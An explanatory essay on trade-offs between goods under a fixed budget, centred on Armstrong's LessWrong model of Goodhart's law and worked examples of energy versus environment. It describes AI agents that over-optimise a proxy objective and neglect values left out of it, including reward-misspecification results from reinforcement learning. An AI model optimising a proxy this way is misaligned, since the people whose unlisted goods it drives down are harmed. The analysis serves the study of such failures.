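# Trade-offs between interdependent goods: why raising one can lower another under a fixed budget

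## The model and the objection about energy and the environment

A trade-off between two goods exists when people can get more of one only by accepting less of the other. Energy and a clean environment are a familiar example. Someone may want plentiful power as well as forests and clean rivers, but the quickest way to get more power may be to strip-mine a forest for the coal beneath it. They then have to decide how much of each to give up.

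The strip mine example comes from a reader's comment on *Using expected utility for Good(hart)* (Armstrong, 2018). Stuart Armstrong, a researcher in artificial intelligence (AI) safety, published the post on LessWrong, a discussion forum. It describes a simple mathematical model of an AI agent that tries to raise many things people care about, some of which it cannot identify. The reader objected that these things are seldom independent of one another, and gave energy and the environment as an example. Armstrong replied in two sentences that the model already allowed for this to a degree. Whether he was right depends on what "independent" means, and the exchange used the idea in several senses at once.

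### Two goods and one budget

A *value variable*, or "good", is a measurable quantity that people want more of, such as the energy supplied in a year or the cleanliness of the environment on some scale. Decision analysts have long worked with such quantities, which they call attributes. Bell (1975), in *A Decision Analysis of Objectives for a Forest Pest Problem*, chose a set of them to judge policies for the forests of eastern Canada, where pest outbreaks killed trees and disrupted logging.

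Take just two value variables, energy *E* and cleanliness of the environment *C*. The *budget* is the fixed total of money, time, effort or computation that an agent can spend on them. Let it be 100. The *default level* of a variable is the value it has when nobody spends anything on it and nothing else affects it. Let both defaults be 0 for now, although a real forest stands there before anyone pays for it. An agent that spends *x* on energy has 100 − *x* left for the environment. Suppose that spending raises each variable to the square root of the sum spent:

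*E* = √*x*  and  *C* = √(100 − *x*)

The square root produces *diminishing returns*, meaning that each unit spent on a variable raises it by less than the one before. The first unit raises energy from 0 to 1, while the hundredth raises it only from 9.95 to 10.

Squaring the two equations and adding them gives *E*² + *C*² = 100. The agent may leave some of the budget unspent, so the *feasible set*, all the combinations of levels it can reach, is a quarter of a disc with radius 10. The curved edge is the *Pareto frontier*, the feasible combinations at which no variable can rise without another falling. Six units of energy and 8 of environment lie on the frontier, because they use the whole budget (36 + 64). Six of each is inside the frontier, because it uses only 72 and the remaining 28 could raise either variable or both. With constant returns, where every unit spent adds the same amount,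 the frontier would be a straight line. Armstrong (2019) came back to the difference between linear and diminishing returns in *When Goodharting is optimal*.

The shape of the frontier depends on production, but which point on it people would like best depends on what they want. Wants are subject to *diminishing marginal value*, which means that each further unit of a good is worth less than the unit before. An exercise in *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* illustrates this without involving production. If money has declining marginal utility, and a given level of wealth is as good for one person as for another, then a richer person who narrows the gap by giving money to a poorer one raises total utility, even though the total amount of money stays the same. In the case of energy, the hundredth unit might be expensive to generate, of little use once generated, or both.

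The two properties can be hard to tell apart mathematically, because an agent that maximises √*x* + √(100 − *x*) spends 50 on each good whether the square roots describe the output of power stations or the agent's appetites.

### A thousand and five variables

Armstrong's 2018 model extends the two-good picture to 1,005 variables, all non-negative with a default of 0. The agent knows that people care about 5 of them. It also knows that people care about 100 of the other 1,000, but not which 100, so each of the 1,000 has a one-in-ten chance of mattering. The budget is 1,000, and a variable that receives *x* takes the value √*x*.

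To make the choices harder, Armstrong then turned some of the 1,000 variables into "stiff" ones, which need forty times as much investment to reach the same value. He varied their number from 1 to 99, so that people always care about at least one variable that is not stiff. Zero is both the default level and the *lower bound* of each variable, which matters for the strip mine. An agent that neglects a variable leaves it at zero, and no action in the model can push it lower.

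*True utility* measures how good a state of the world is, counting all value variables. A *proxy* is a simpler objective that someone gives the agent to maximise instead. The mean of the five known variables is a proxy because it leaves out the hundred that the agent cannot identify. An agent that maximises this proxy puts 200 into each of the five, raising each to just above 14, and ignores everything else.

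Armstrong called this a classic Goodhart scenario, after the economist Charles Goodhart, whose law holds that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. People choose a measure because it usually correlates with what they want, but optimizing hard for the measure alone can break that correlation.

Armstrong's *All I know is Goodhart* (2019) uses the example of a factory to show how far a proxy can diverge from true utility. The true utility is the number of nails produced, and the proxy is the number of straight pieces of metal. As a powerful agent takes control of more of the world's metal, the number of straight pieces keeps rising while the number of nails falls sharply.

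Armstrong's post defended maximising expected utility against people who conclude from cases like this that an agent should not do so. Expected utility is the average of the utilities of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Armstrong proposed writing the agent's ignorance into the objective. Instead of maximising the mean of the five variables it knows, the agent can maximise the expected mean of all 105 that people care about. A more cautious agent can maximise the expected value of the *lowest* of the 105, so that neglecting a single good lowers the whole score. Both objectives make the agent spread its budget far beyond the five known variables, and the cautious agent spreads it furthest.

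Armstrong acknowledged that the set-up assumes that the agent has been given a complete list of candidate variables, and that people want each one high if they care about it at all. He did not know how an agent would draw up this list itself, or how it should treat a variable that people might want either high or low. He put the first limit more bluntly in 2021, writing in *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* that the Goodhart problem will always remain if some of the key variables are missing.

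### The objection and the reply

The reader objected that variables in the real world "are rarely completely independent". Raising one may lower others, possibly including one of the five that carry the most weight. For example, someone may value a clean environment and also want to maximise a civilisation's energy production, which "might involve strip-mining a forest or two".

In this example, the agent knows about both goods. Armstrong's model is built around ignorance of which variables matter, and his remedy is meant to handle that ignorance. An agent with a perfect list of everything people value would still face the strip mine's trade-off between energy and the environment.

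Armstrong replied that the diminishing returns of investing the agent's budget capture this lack of independence "to some extent", since increasing one variable leaves less of the budget for the others and so must reduce at least one of them. He added that it seems possible to model more complicated trade-offs in a similar way. He also wrote in the post itself that if the trade-off is more complicated than the one in the example, a more complicated optimal policy will handle it.

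Both parts are vague. "To some extent" leaves open how much of the problem a budget captures, and the reason in brackets mentions only the budget, although the explanation in the rest of the sentence is diminishing returns. "In a similar way" might mean making increases in some variables use up more of the budget, as Armstrong had done with the stiff ones. It might equally mean adding a term to the equations for the damage that one variable does to another, which would be a larger change to the model.

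The same reader also asked about adversaries, people who notice resources flowing into a proxy and divert them to their own ends, and about human values that change over time. Armstrong conceded that the model covers neither. He claimed partial success only on independence, so that is the only part of his reply that can be tested.

Another commenter raised a similar difficulty in terms of Goodhart's law. They thought the approach useful but saw two kinds of error that it does not address. One is regime change, where the relationship to the important variables shifts after the agent has started to optimise. The other is causal error, where an action has perverse effects on variables that everyone already knows to be important. An agent makes a causal error, for example, if it digs a strip mine without foreseeing the loss of the forest. Armstrong addressed only regime change, answering that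 an agent will optimise more conservatively if it expects such a change and its utility function includes that expectation. A further commenter admitted to having no proof but suspected that there are too many variables for any agent to do the calculation.

### What "not independent" can mean

In *budget competition*, one variable falls because an agent spends money on another instead. If *y* is the sum spent on the environment, then the state of the environment is *C* = *f*(*y*), which doesn't depend on energy. Energy affects the environment only because *x*, the sum spent on energy, and *y* must add up to 100. If a donor gave the agent an extra sum that could be spent only on power stations, energy would rise and the environment would not change.

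In a *direct effect*, producing one variable changes another regardless of how much anyone spends on the second. The formula becomes *C* = *g*(*y*, *E*), and when the effect is harmful, *g* falls as *E* rises. The donor's gift now makes the environment worse, although nobody has cut environmental spending. Strip-mining, for example, removes the forest even if the mine's owner never meant to spend anything on trees. Direct effects can also be helpful. Forest on a hillside, for example, keeps silt out of the hydroelectric reservoir below it, so more of one good brings more of the other.

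*Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions* uses the term "non-interference failure" for cases where an agent has correctly learned how variables are connected but fails to model how its own actions affect those connections. A planner who judges the state of the forest from a survey done before the mine opened makes this mistake.

The goods may also depend on each other *in what people value*, so that the value of one depends on the level of the other. This is a property of true utility, written *U*(*E*, *C*), and is separate from any effect of mining or money. If *U* = *E* + *C*, a further unit of clean environment is worth the same however much energy there is. If *U* is the lower of the two levels, then at 6 units of energy and 8 of environment, a further unit of environment adds nothing, while a further unit of energy adds one unit of utility. Someone in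 an unheated house may feel roughly this way about a nature reserve. In this example, the energy supply affects how much a gain or loss of forest matters without changing the amount of forest. Armstrong's cautious objective, the lowest of the 105 variables, has this kind of dependence by construction, while their mean does not.

In the Canadian study, Bell kept production separate from value. He developed a criterion for judging policies that foresters could use with a simulation model of the forest. The simulation predicted what a policy would do to the trees, and a value function over the attributes rated the result. The LessWrong exchange doesn't separate the two, which makes it easy to confuse one sense of dependence with another.

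Statisticians use "not independent" in yet another sense, for variables that move together. Such a *correlation* is evidence of some mechanism, but it is not itself a way for one good to lower another. If records show that forest shrank in the years when energy output grew, money may have moved from conservation to power stations, miners may have cleared the land, or a growing population may have needed both electricity and farmland.

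Goodhart wrote that an observed statistical regularity tends to collapse once people put pressure on it for purposes of control (quoted in Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*). Manheim (2018), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, warns that applying metrics naively can distort the system being measured and undermine the original goal. A computer program can also treat a correlation as a cause. Ashton (2021) showed this with a simple example of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. A standard off-policy program, which learned from behaviour other than the policy it was learning, acted on a variable that was correlated with its goal but did not reliably cause it. An on-policy program, which learned from its own current behaviour, did not act on that variable. A planner therefore cannot infer from a correlation between energy and forest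 how raising energy will affect the forest.

The reader is right that raising one variable may lower others, whether through budget competition or direct effects. However, the strip mine is an example of a direct effect, while the reason Armstrong gave in brackets describes budget competition. Suppose that in one model, power stations and conservation affect each other only by drawing on the same budget, and in another, the mine itself destroys the forest. Do the two models allow the same combinations of energy and forest, and would they lead an agent to the same choice?

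## How a fixed budget makes goods compete

When power stations and conservation compete only for money, the best split of an agent's budget depends on how much it wants each good and how quickly the returns diminish.

### The allocation rule

Suppose an agent wants to maximise 3*E* + 4*C*. The numbers 3 and 4 are *weights*, the amounts that each extra unit of *E* and *C* adds to the agent's objective. As before, the budget is 100 and spending *x* on a good raises it to √*x*.

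If the agent starts with an even split, each good is at about 7.07, and one more unit of spending would raise either by about 0.07. Moving one unit from energy to the environment therefore loses 3 × 0.07 = 0.21 and gains 4 × 0.07 = 0.28, so the agent should move it. Each transfer makes the next one less valuable, because the return on environmental spending falls while the return on energy spending rises. The agent should stop when a transfer in either direction would gain nothing.

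Economists would say that the last unit spent on energy had an *opportunity cost* of 0.28. Henderson defines the term in *Opportunity Cost* as the value of the next-best use of a resource. Someone who goes to the cinema instead of reading a book gives up the pleasure of the book as well as the price of the ticket. At the even split, the last unit spent on energy brought in less than its opportunity cost.

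For any number of goods, let *w*ᵢ be the weight of good *i*, *x*ᵢ the sum spent on it, *f*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ) the level it reaches and *B* the budget. The agent maximises

*w*₁*f*₁(*x*₁) + … + *w*ₙ*f*ₙ(*x*ₙ)  subject to  *x*₁ + … + *x*ₙ = *B*

The *marginal return* on a good, written *f*ᵢ′(*x*ᵢ), is the rate at which further spending raises its level. When no transfer can improve the total, every good that receives money has the same weighted marginal return:

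*w*ᵢ*f*ᵢ′(*x*ᵢ) = λ

A good receives nothing if even its first unit of spending would bring in less than λ. For the square root, the marginal return is 1/(2√*x*), so *w*ᵢ/(2√*x*ᵢ) = λ. Solving for the spending gives *x*ᵢ = *w*ᵢ²/(4λ²). Since λ is the same for every good, spending is proportional to the *square* of the weight:

*x*ᵢ = *B* × *w*ᵢ² / (*w*₁² + … + *w*ₙ²)

With weights of 3 and 4, the squares are 9 and 16, so the agent spends 36 on energy and 64 on the environment. The goods reach levels of 6 and 8, a point on the frontier from the previous section. Both weighted marginal returns are 0.25 (3/12 and 4/16), so one more unit of budget would add roughly 0.25 to the objective. Each good's level is proportional to its weight, so a good with twice the weight reaches twice the level and takes four times the money.

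With square-root returns, any good with a positive weight gets some money, because its marginal return is unlimited at zero spending. Other kinds of diminishing returns don't guarantee this. If spending *x* raises a good to ln(1 + *x*), the marginal return starts at 1 and falls to about 0.01 after 100 units. An agent with a budget of 100 and weights of 1 and 0.005 would spend all of it on the first good.

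### The 2018 model in numbers

The model in *Using expected utility for Good(hart)* has a budget of 1,000, 5 known variables and 1,000 uncertain ones, and 100 of the uncertain variables matter. The rule gives exact allocations for this model.

The agent that puts 200 into each of the five known variables scores 14.1 on its proxy. But the other 100 variables that people care about are at 0, so the mean of all 105 is only 5 × 14.1 / 105 = 0.67.

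Now suppose the agent maximises the expected mean of all 105. An uncertain variable has a one-in-ten chance of mattering, so a unit of it is worth, on average, a tenth as much as a unit of a known variable. Spending is proportional to the square of these weights, 1 and 0.1, so if the agent spends *y* on each uncertain variable, it spends 100*y* on each known one. The total is 5 × 100*y* + 1,000*y* = 1,500*y* = 1,000, so *y* = 0.67. Each known variable receives 66.7 and reaches 8.2, while each uncertain one receives 0.67 and reaches 0.82. The expected mean rises to 1.17.

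This is an improvement of 73%, even though the agent spends 600 of its 1,000 units on the 900 variables that nobody cares about. Spreading the budget helps because the first units spent on a variable raise it the most. Spending 0.67 on an untouched variable raises it by 0.82, while adding the same amount to a known variable that already has 66.7 raises it by only 0.04. Even after multiplying by the one-in-ten chance that the untouched variable matters, the gain is twice as large. An agent that knew which hundred mattered could do much better, putting 9.5 into each of the 105 and reaching a mean of 3.1.

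### Stiff variables

Armstrong made stiff variables forty times as expensive to raise, so a stiff variable that receives *x* reaches √(*x*/40). Repeating the derivation with this formula makes spending proportional to *w*²/40, so the agent spends one-fortieth as much on a stiff variable as on an ordinary uncertain one. Because each unit of money also raises the stiff variable less, it ends up at one-fortieth of the ordinary level.

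With 99 stiff variables, the most that the model allows, the results are as follows.

| Agent's objective | Each known variable | Each ordinary uncertain variable | Each stiff variable | Expected mean of the 105 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the 5 known variables, none stiff | 14.1 | 0 | – | 0.67 |
| Expected mean of the 105, none stiff | 8.2 | 0.82 | – | 1.17 |
| Expected mean of the 105, 99 stiff | 8.4 | 0.84 | 0.02 | 1.13 |

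The 99 stiff variables together receive less than 2 of the 1,000 units. On average, people care about roughly ten of them. Raising all 99 to the level of the ordinary uncertain variables would take about 2,800 units, almost three times the budget, so an agent that maximises a mean has good reason to leave them alone. The expected mean falls only slightly, from 1.17 to 1.13.

Armstrong still thought this result unsatisfactory, because people lose a lot when something they care about is close to zero, so he turned to the more cautious objective based on the lowest variable. In his 2019 post, he described a similar bias in agents that are unsure which of many objectives is right. Such an agent puts its effort into the few objectives that are easy to satisfy and not too unlikely. He compared this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the winning bidder tends to be whoever overestimated the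 prize.

His remedy was to rescale the objectives before combining them, though he warned that all the standard methods introduce small distortions. A commenter took rescaling to mean stretching each objective to run from 0 to 1, and noted that this amounts to changing the weights. In the 2018 model, this means dividing each variable by the level it would reach with the entire budget, which is 31.6 for an ordinary variable and 5 for a stiff one. The agent then spends 0.67 on every uncertain variable, stiff or not. The stiff ones rise from 0.02 to 0.13, and the expected mean falls only slightly, from 1.13 to 1.10. But the correction works by treating a unit of a stiff variable as worth more than a unit of any other, and people may not value them that way.

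### Constant returns and the robot

With constant returns, the marginal return on a good never falls, so the agent spends its whole budget on the good with the highest weighted return. Suppose each variable in the 2018 model rose by one for every unit of money spent on it. Each unit would add 1 to the weighted total if spent on a known variable and 0.1 if spent on an uncertain one. The agent would spend everything on the five known variables and nothing on the thousand others, as it did under the proxy. Writing the agent's ignorance into its objective, as Armstrong proposed, changes what the agent does in this model only because returns diminish.

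A fixed budget makes goods compete, with or without diminishing returns. Diminishing returns make it worthwhile to divide the budget between the goods instead of spending it all on one. His reply about energy and the environment conflated these two effects.

Armstrong illustrated the difference in 2019 with a robot that has turns as its budget. Each turn, it can move one square left or right, or stay put. The robot assigns a 50.1% probability to its task being to spend turns on the left-hand square, and 49.9% to its being to spend them on the right-hand one. A turn on the correct square earns a reward of 1, so the expected reward is 0.501 for a turn on the left and 0.499 for a turn on the right. The robot therefore goes left and stays there forever.

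Armstrong defended this apparently extreme behaviour. Someone who cared only about the right-hand square, and did not yet know which square the robot would favour, would agree that it should back the more likely one. Going back and forth would waste turns on the square in between. He suggested that the policy feels wrong because people know their own preferences are not linear. They do not see a universe with twice as much friendship and no fun as equally good.

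He then made the rewards diminish slightly. After *n* turns on a square, the next turn there earns 1/(log *n* + 1) instead of 1. The robot also discounts future rewards, since otherwise it would have no best policy, the ideal being infinitely many turns on the left followed by infinitely many on the right. As long as neither probability is zero, the robot keeps returning to both squares forever, because the reward for staying put falls towards zero and a trip to the other square eventually becomes worthwhile.

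"At some point" can be a very long time. Suppose the robot is only 1% confident in the right-hand square. Ignoring travel and discounting, and using natural logarithms, it will first prefer the right when 0.99/(log *n* + 1) falls below 0.01, which takes more than 10⁴² turns. Returns that diminish this slowly protect a good that the agent thinks almost as likely to matter as its rival, but in practice they do little for one it thinks unlikely. The square root in the 2018 model does far more for improbable goods.

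A commenter on the 2019 post worried that an agent would struggle to work out how returns diminish, and that a wrong guess would lead to milder versions of the same problem. Averaging over several guesses might not help, because the functions that diminish most slowly would dominate the average. Armstrong again suggested rescaling the functions.

### Bowed and flat frontiers

Diminishing returns also make the frontier bow outward. Suppose one plan spends the whole budget of 100 on energy and reaches 10 units of it, and another does the same for the environment. An agent that averages the two plans spends 50 on each good. Constant returns would give it 5 units of each, but with diminishing returns the first 50 spent on a good achieves more than the last 50, so the agent gets 7.07 units of each. The same argument applies to any two plans on the frontier, so the curve between them always lies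 outside the straight line that joins them.

According to an economics textbook from Macmillan, the frontier also bows outward because resources suit different uses. People with a talent for music would make poor accountants, so an economy that keeps adding accountants eventually has to recruit the musicians. Increasing returns would instead make the frontier bow inward. If spending *x* raised a good to *x*²/100, an even split would yield only 25 of each good, while spending the whole budget on one would yield 100 of it.

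The slope of the frontier shows the opportunity cost of one good in units of the other. On the square-root frontier, where *E*² + *C*² = 100, a small increase in energy lowers environment by *E*/*C* times as much. At 6 units of energy and 8 of environment, that ratio is 0.75. An agent that gives energy a weight of 3 and environment a weight of 4 chooses this point because it also values a unit of energy at 0.75 units of environment.

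### Errors in the weights

Nobody knows exactly how much energy and the environment are worth, and the shape of the frontier affects how much value is lost when the weights are wrong. Suppose the true weights are 0.55 for energy and 0.45 for the environment, but the agent swaps them. On the bowed frontier, it chooses 6.3 units of energy and 7.7 of environment instead of 7.7 and 6.3, which lowers the true weighted sum by 2%. On a flat frontier with the same endpoints, where *E* + *C* = 10, it chooses all environment instead of all energy, which lowers the sum by 18%.

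If the true weights are 0.501 and 0.499 and the agent again swaps them, the loss is less than 0.001% on the bowed frontier and 0.4% on the flat one. On the flat frontier, though, the agent still switches from all of one good to all of the other. The 0.4% figure holds only if people value the goods at constant rates. If they need some of each, having none of one could be far worse.

In general, if the weights are scaled to have length 1, turning them through a small angle θ (in radians) moves the best point a distance of about *R*θ along the frontier and lowers the weighted sum by about *R*θ²/2. *R* is the radius of curvature, which is the radius of the circle that best fits the frontier at that point. It is 10 everywhere on the square-root frontier. A flatter frontier has a larger *R*, and on a straight one the best point can jump from one end to the other. *Pareto sensitivity, most-changing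 sub-fronts, and knee solutions* (Giovannelli, Raimundo and Vicente, 2025) uses the term "Pareto sensitivity" for how much an optimal point responds to changes in parameters such as the weights.

Molinaro (2020), in *Curvature of Feasible Sets in Offline and Online Optimization*, covers any number of goods. He considers "strongly convex" feasible sets, which contain a ball around the midpoint of any two of their points, with a radius that grows with the square of the distance between the points. The boundary of such a set therefore has no flat stretches. For weights of length 1, the best point in the set moves at most in proportion to the change in the weights. This is not guaranteed for a square, as Molinaro shows with one whose corners lie at (±1, ±1). In his example, an algorithm picks whichever point would have done best against the sum of all past objectives. After the first step, the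 weights change only slightly, alternating between (1, −0.1) and (1, 0.1), but the algorithm's choice jumps back and forth between two corners.

Engineers face the same problem when they weigh one design criterion against another. In *Comparing Scalar Objective Functions for Multi-Criteria Engineering Optimization*, Frommann (2026) varied the weight on one of two criteria from 0.01 to 0.99 and recorded which design a weighted sum selected. His criteria, such as mass and drag, are to be minimized, so the front he calls convex corresponds to the outward-bowed one here. On that front, the selected design moved smoothly through the middle at intermediate weights. On the inward-bowed front, the weighted sum selected only the two endpoints and jumped between them.

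Even on Frommann's favourable front, many weights led to an endpoint. His formula for the curve implies that about half of the 99 settings do, because the slope stays finite at both ends. An outward bow therefore makes extreme choices less likely but does not rule them out. The course text *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024) advises caution with weighted sums when nobody knows the shape of the front in advance.

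Armstrong drew the same contrast for an agent that is unsure what people want. When the frontier bows outward, a middling outcome partly satisfies every objective and small errors have small effects, but when it is flat, small errors are likely to push the outcome to one end of the frontier. A commenter added that real frontiers often have stretches of both kinds, and that the outward-bowed stretches usually keep an agent from concentrating entirely on one objective.

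Flat stretches are standard in reinforcement learning. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) represents a reward as a linear function on a flat-sided feasible set. An agent that keeps increasing a proxy reward eventually reaches one of the sides and moves along it. The true reward can start to fall only if the angle between the true and proxy rewards is larger than the angle between the proxy and the perpendicular to that side. On the line *E* + *C* = 10, the perpendicular corresponds to equal weights. A proxy with weights of 0.501 and 0.499 is about a tenth of a degree from it, so a tiny error in the proxy is enough to send the agent to the wrong end of the line.

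The agent can make larger errors without losing much when returns diminish as fast as they do in the 2018 model. *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, a reply to Armstrong's approach, points out that Bayesian methods are not always calibrated, so events they rate at one in ten may not happen one time in ten. Suppose Armstrong's agent gives each uncertain variable a chance of one in twenty when the right figure is one in ten. With no stiff variables, it halves its spending on each uncertain variable, from 0.67 to 0.33, and the expected mean drops from 1.17 to 1.10, a loss of about 6%.

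### What budget competition predicts

If goods compete only through a budget, a neglected good can fall only to its default level. The agent cannot spend less than zero on the environment, so *C* = *f*(*y*) cannot drop below *f*(0). Suppose a forest already stands and conservation only adds to it, so that *C* = 5 + √*y*. An agent that puts its whole budget into power stations still leaves the environment at 5. The default can still be far below the current level, as with a river that stays clean only because a treatment plant runs constantly.

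The first units of a good should also require giving up very little of the other. On the square-root frontier, an agent that has spent everything on the environment can raise energy from 0 to 1 by giving up 0.05 units of environment. Raising energy from 9 to 10 requires giving up the last 4.4 units. This prediction holds only if returns diminish from the first unit. A dam generates nothing until builders finish it, so the first unit of hydroelectric power may take more of the budget than any later unit.

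Money from outside the budget can raise one good without lowering any other. Armstrong discussed this with a commenter who suspected that limited resources made objectives work against each other. The commenter distinguished gaining resources, which can benefit every objective, from spending them. Armstrong replied that spending is generally zero-sum, meaning roughly that an agent can use a fixed budget to raise either of two objectives independently. He contrasted this with cases where raising one objective lowers the other or makes it harder to raise.

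Suppose the donor from the previous section gives 28 units, again for power stations only, to the agent that was spending 36 on energy and 64 on the environment. If the agent leaves its own spending alone, energy rises from 6 to 8 and the environment stays at 8. But the agent does better, given its weights of 3 and 4, if it moves about 18 units of its own money from energy to conservation. Energy then rises from 6 to only 6.8, while the environment rises from 8 to 9.1, so a gift meant only for power stations improves the environment too.

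## When producing one good damages another directly

The gift for power stations could improve the environment only because generating more energy did not itself damage the environment. A strip mine, by contrast, removes the forest above the coal no matter how much anyone spends on trees.

### A model with a strip mine

The smallest model of this keeps the budget of 100 and the square roots, and adds one term for the damage:

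*E* = √*x*  and  *C* = √*y* − *aE*,  with *x* + *y* = 100

Here *a* is the amount of environment destroyed by producing one unit of energy. When *a* is 0, this is the budget-only model. The table compares that case with *a* = 0.5, where producing two units of energy destroys one unit of environment.

| | Budget only (*a* = 0) | Direct damage (*a* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Environment if all the money goes to energy | 0 | −5 |
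| Environment with 50 spent on each good | 7.07 | 3.54 |
| The same, after 50 of new money for energy | 7.07 | 2.07 |
| Slope of the frontier at *E* = 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Best spending on energy and environment for *E* + *C* | 50 and 50 | 20 and 80 |
| *E* + *C* under the best plan | 14.14 | 11.18 |
| *E* + *C* if the agent ignores the damage | 14.14 | 10.61 |

An environment of −5 is below the default level, and competition for money alone cannot push it below that level. The minus sign depends only on where the scale starts. The standing forest from the previous section, which stayed at 5 when the agent spent everything on power stations, would now fall to 0.

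The two versions differ most clearly when the budget grows. In both, spending the extra 50 on power stations raises energy from 7.07 to 10. The environment does not change in the budget-only version, but in the other version it falls by half a unit for each of the 2.93 extra units of energy.

The agent can respond by moving its own money, but this no longer keeps the environment from falling. Take the agent that gave energy a weight of 3 and the environment a weight of 4. Each unit of energy adds 3 to its objective but lowers the environment by 0.5, which subtracts 0.5 × 4 = 2, so the net weight of energy is 1. The agent therefore spends only 5.9 on energy and 94.1 on the environment, reaching levels of 2.4 and 8.5. The donor then gives it 28 units for power stations. Even if the agent moves all of its own money to conservation, energy rises to 5.3 and the environment falls to 7.4. When the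 goods competed only for money, the same gift raised the environment from 8 to 9.1. The agent is still right to accept the gift, since its weighted total rises from 41 to 45.

The direct damage also makes the first units of energy reduce the environment by more. The frontier is now *C* = √(100 − *E*²) − *aE*, and its slope is −*E*/√(100 − *E*²) − *a*, which equals −*a* at zero energy. Raising energy from 0 to 1 now takes 0.55 units of environment, eleven times the 0.05 units it took without the damage.

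The allocation rule from the previous section still works if the agent uses the net weight of energy, *w*ₑ − *aw*꜀, where *w*ₑ and *w*꜀ are the weights of the two goods. For the sum *E* + *C*, the net weight is 0.5, so the squared weights are 0.25 and 1, and the best split is 20 for energy and 80 for the other good. An agent that ignores the damage spends 50 on each and loses 5% of the total. The loss grows quickly with *a*. At *a* = 1, every unit of energy destroys as much as it adds, so it is best to produce none, which gives a total of 10, compared with 7.07 from spending 50 on each. With direct damage, square-root returns therefore no longer guarantee that every good with a positive weight gets some money.

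### How much diminishing returns capture

Armstrong told the reader in the comments on *Using expected utility for Good(hart)* that the diminishing returns of a budget captured the dependence between goods "to some extent". They capture the sign of the trade-off, since an agent on the frontier has to give up some environment to get more energy with or without the mine. But a model with only diminishing returns gets the minimum level of the environment wrong, omits the harm done by new money, and makes it seem that the first units of energy require giving up almost no environment. An agent that relies on this model produces too much energy.

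No curve for conservation, however quickly its returns diminish, lets the environment fall below its default or makes new money for energy harmful. The slope is weaker evidence of a direct effect, because a budget alone can produce the same slope. With constant returns, for example, the budget-only frontier has a slope of −1 from the start. A planner who sees that the first units of energy noticeably reduce environmental quality therefore cannot tell whether the cause is a direct effect or just returns that diminish slowly.

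Armstrong's second sentence, that more complicated trade-offs could be modelled "in a similar way", can be read in two ways. One is that energy should be made stiff, like some of the variables in his own model. If energy is four times as expensive, so that *E* = √(*x*/4), the agent that maximises *E* + *C* spends 20 on energy and 80 on the environment and reaches a total of 11.18, exactly as it does in the strip-mine model. The spending and total match only because the two goods have equal weight, and the amounts of each good still differ. The stiff model gives 2.2 units of energy and 8.9 of environment, while the strip-mine model gives 4.5 and 6.7. With a weight of 3 on energy and 4 on the environment, the agent spends 12.3 on energy in the stiff model, compared with 5.9 in the strip-mine model. The stiff model also leaves out the direct damage, since a gift to the power station does not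 harm the environment.

The other reading is to change the equation for the budget, and this works much better. In the strip-mine model, *x* = *E*² and *y* = (*C* + *aE*)², so the budget becomes

*E*² + (*C* + *aE*)² ≤ 100

With *a* = 0.5, this expands to 1.25*E*² + *EC* + *C*² ≤ 100. Because of the *cross term* *EC*, each further unit of environment uses more of the budget when there is more energy. A single inequality of the kind Armstrong was already using therefore describes the whole frontier, which supports the second half of his reply.

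On a graph, the cross term moves every point of the old quarter-disc down by half its energy. Straight lines stay straight under this move, so the frontier still bows outward and a weighted sum can still select any point on it. But at the best plan for *E* + *C*, the radius of curvature is about 20 instead of 10, so a small error in the weights lowers *E* + *C* by about twice as much as before.

Spending on the environment cannot be negative, so *C* has a floor of −*aE*, which is 0 when there is no energy and −5 when there are 10 units. The general model in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) can represent the cross term but not this floor, because it gives each good a fixed lower bound. The model allows any number of goods and has a single constraint whose left-hand side rises with each of them. In the paper's example, a website that recommends content trades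 off advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of its community. The squares of the four may add up to at most 100, which extends the quarter-disc to four goods. The paper uses the model to prove theorems about goods that an objective omits.

No fixed lower bound on environment fits the strip mine exactly. A bound of 0 excludes the outcome with 10 units of energy and −5 of environment, which the agent can reach by spending the whole budget on energy. A bound of −5 allows an outcome with no energy and −5 of environment, which the agent can't reach because the damage comes only from mining for energy.

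A single inequality also doesn't show how the money is spent. Raising the right-hand side from 100 to 150 moves the whole frontier outward, so more of both goods becomes possible. But the environment gets worse if all 50 extra units go to power stations, and we need the two original equations, one for each good, to see that.

### Weak and strong interactions

Armstrong came close to this conclusion a year later, in a comment on his 2019 post. He called a negative interaction between two objectives weak if raising one makes the other harder to raise from a fixed budget, and strong if raising one lowers the other. Positive interactions can also be weak or strong. He drew the distinction because diminishing returns reduce the impact of weak negative interactions but "can't solve" strong ones.

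The strip mine is a strong interaction. For a weak one, suppose that power stations raise the price of land, so that a given sum buys less forest: *C* = √*y*/(1 + 0.1*E*). At 10 units of energy, that sum buys half as much conservation as it would with no energy production. Suppose also that the agent gives energy a weight of 4 and the environment a weight of 1, and plans with full knowledge of the interaction. The environment then reaches 2.4 if the goods compete only for money, 0.6 if power stations also raise land prices, and −2.1 with the strip mine.

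These numbers support Armstrong's claim. With square-root returns, the agent always spends something on a neglected good. If the interaction only makes that spending less effective, the good still ends up above its default. When the interaction is strong, the agent still spends something on the environment, but not enough to offset the damage from the mine. Diminishing returns slow the damage because later units of money produce less energy, but each unit of energy does as much harm as the first.

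The two cases are harder to separate than their definitions suggest. With 50 spent on each good, a gift of 50 for power stations lowers the environment from 4.1 to 3.5 in the land-price model too. This makes sense if conservation groups have to rent their land every year. A trust that already owned its forest would keep it and pay the higher price only for additional land. In either case the environment stays above its default, whereas the strip mine could push it below.

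Armstrong first described the harmful cases as "negative sum". A commenter objected that what mattered was whether the best outcome for one objective pushed the other below its default, not the sum. In the strip mine example, an agent that spends everything on energy gets 10 units of it and −5 of environment. The sum is 5, above the default total of 0, but the environment is worse off than if nobody had done anything. Armstrong accepted the objection and corrected the post, noting that the choice of default is often subjective.

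He also worried less about scarce resources, since much of the economy benefits everyone despite them, than about antagonistic preferences, where a win for one is a loss for the other. His example was the conflict between maximising flourishing lives and negative utilitarianism, the view that reducing suffering matters above all. In a version of his robot problem where serving one objective penalises the other, the robot still serves the more likely one. In the strip mine example, geology causes the same conflict, and someone who wants both goods equally still faces it.

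### When one good helps the other

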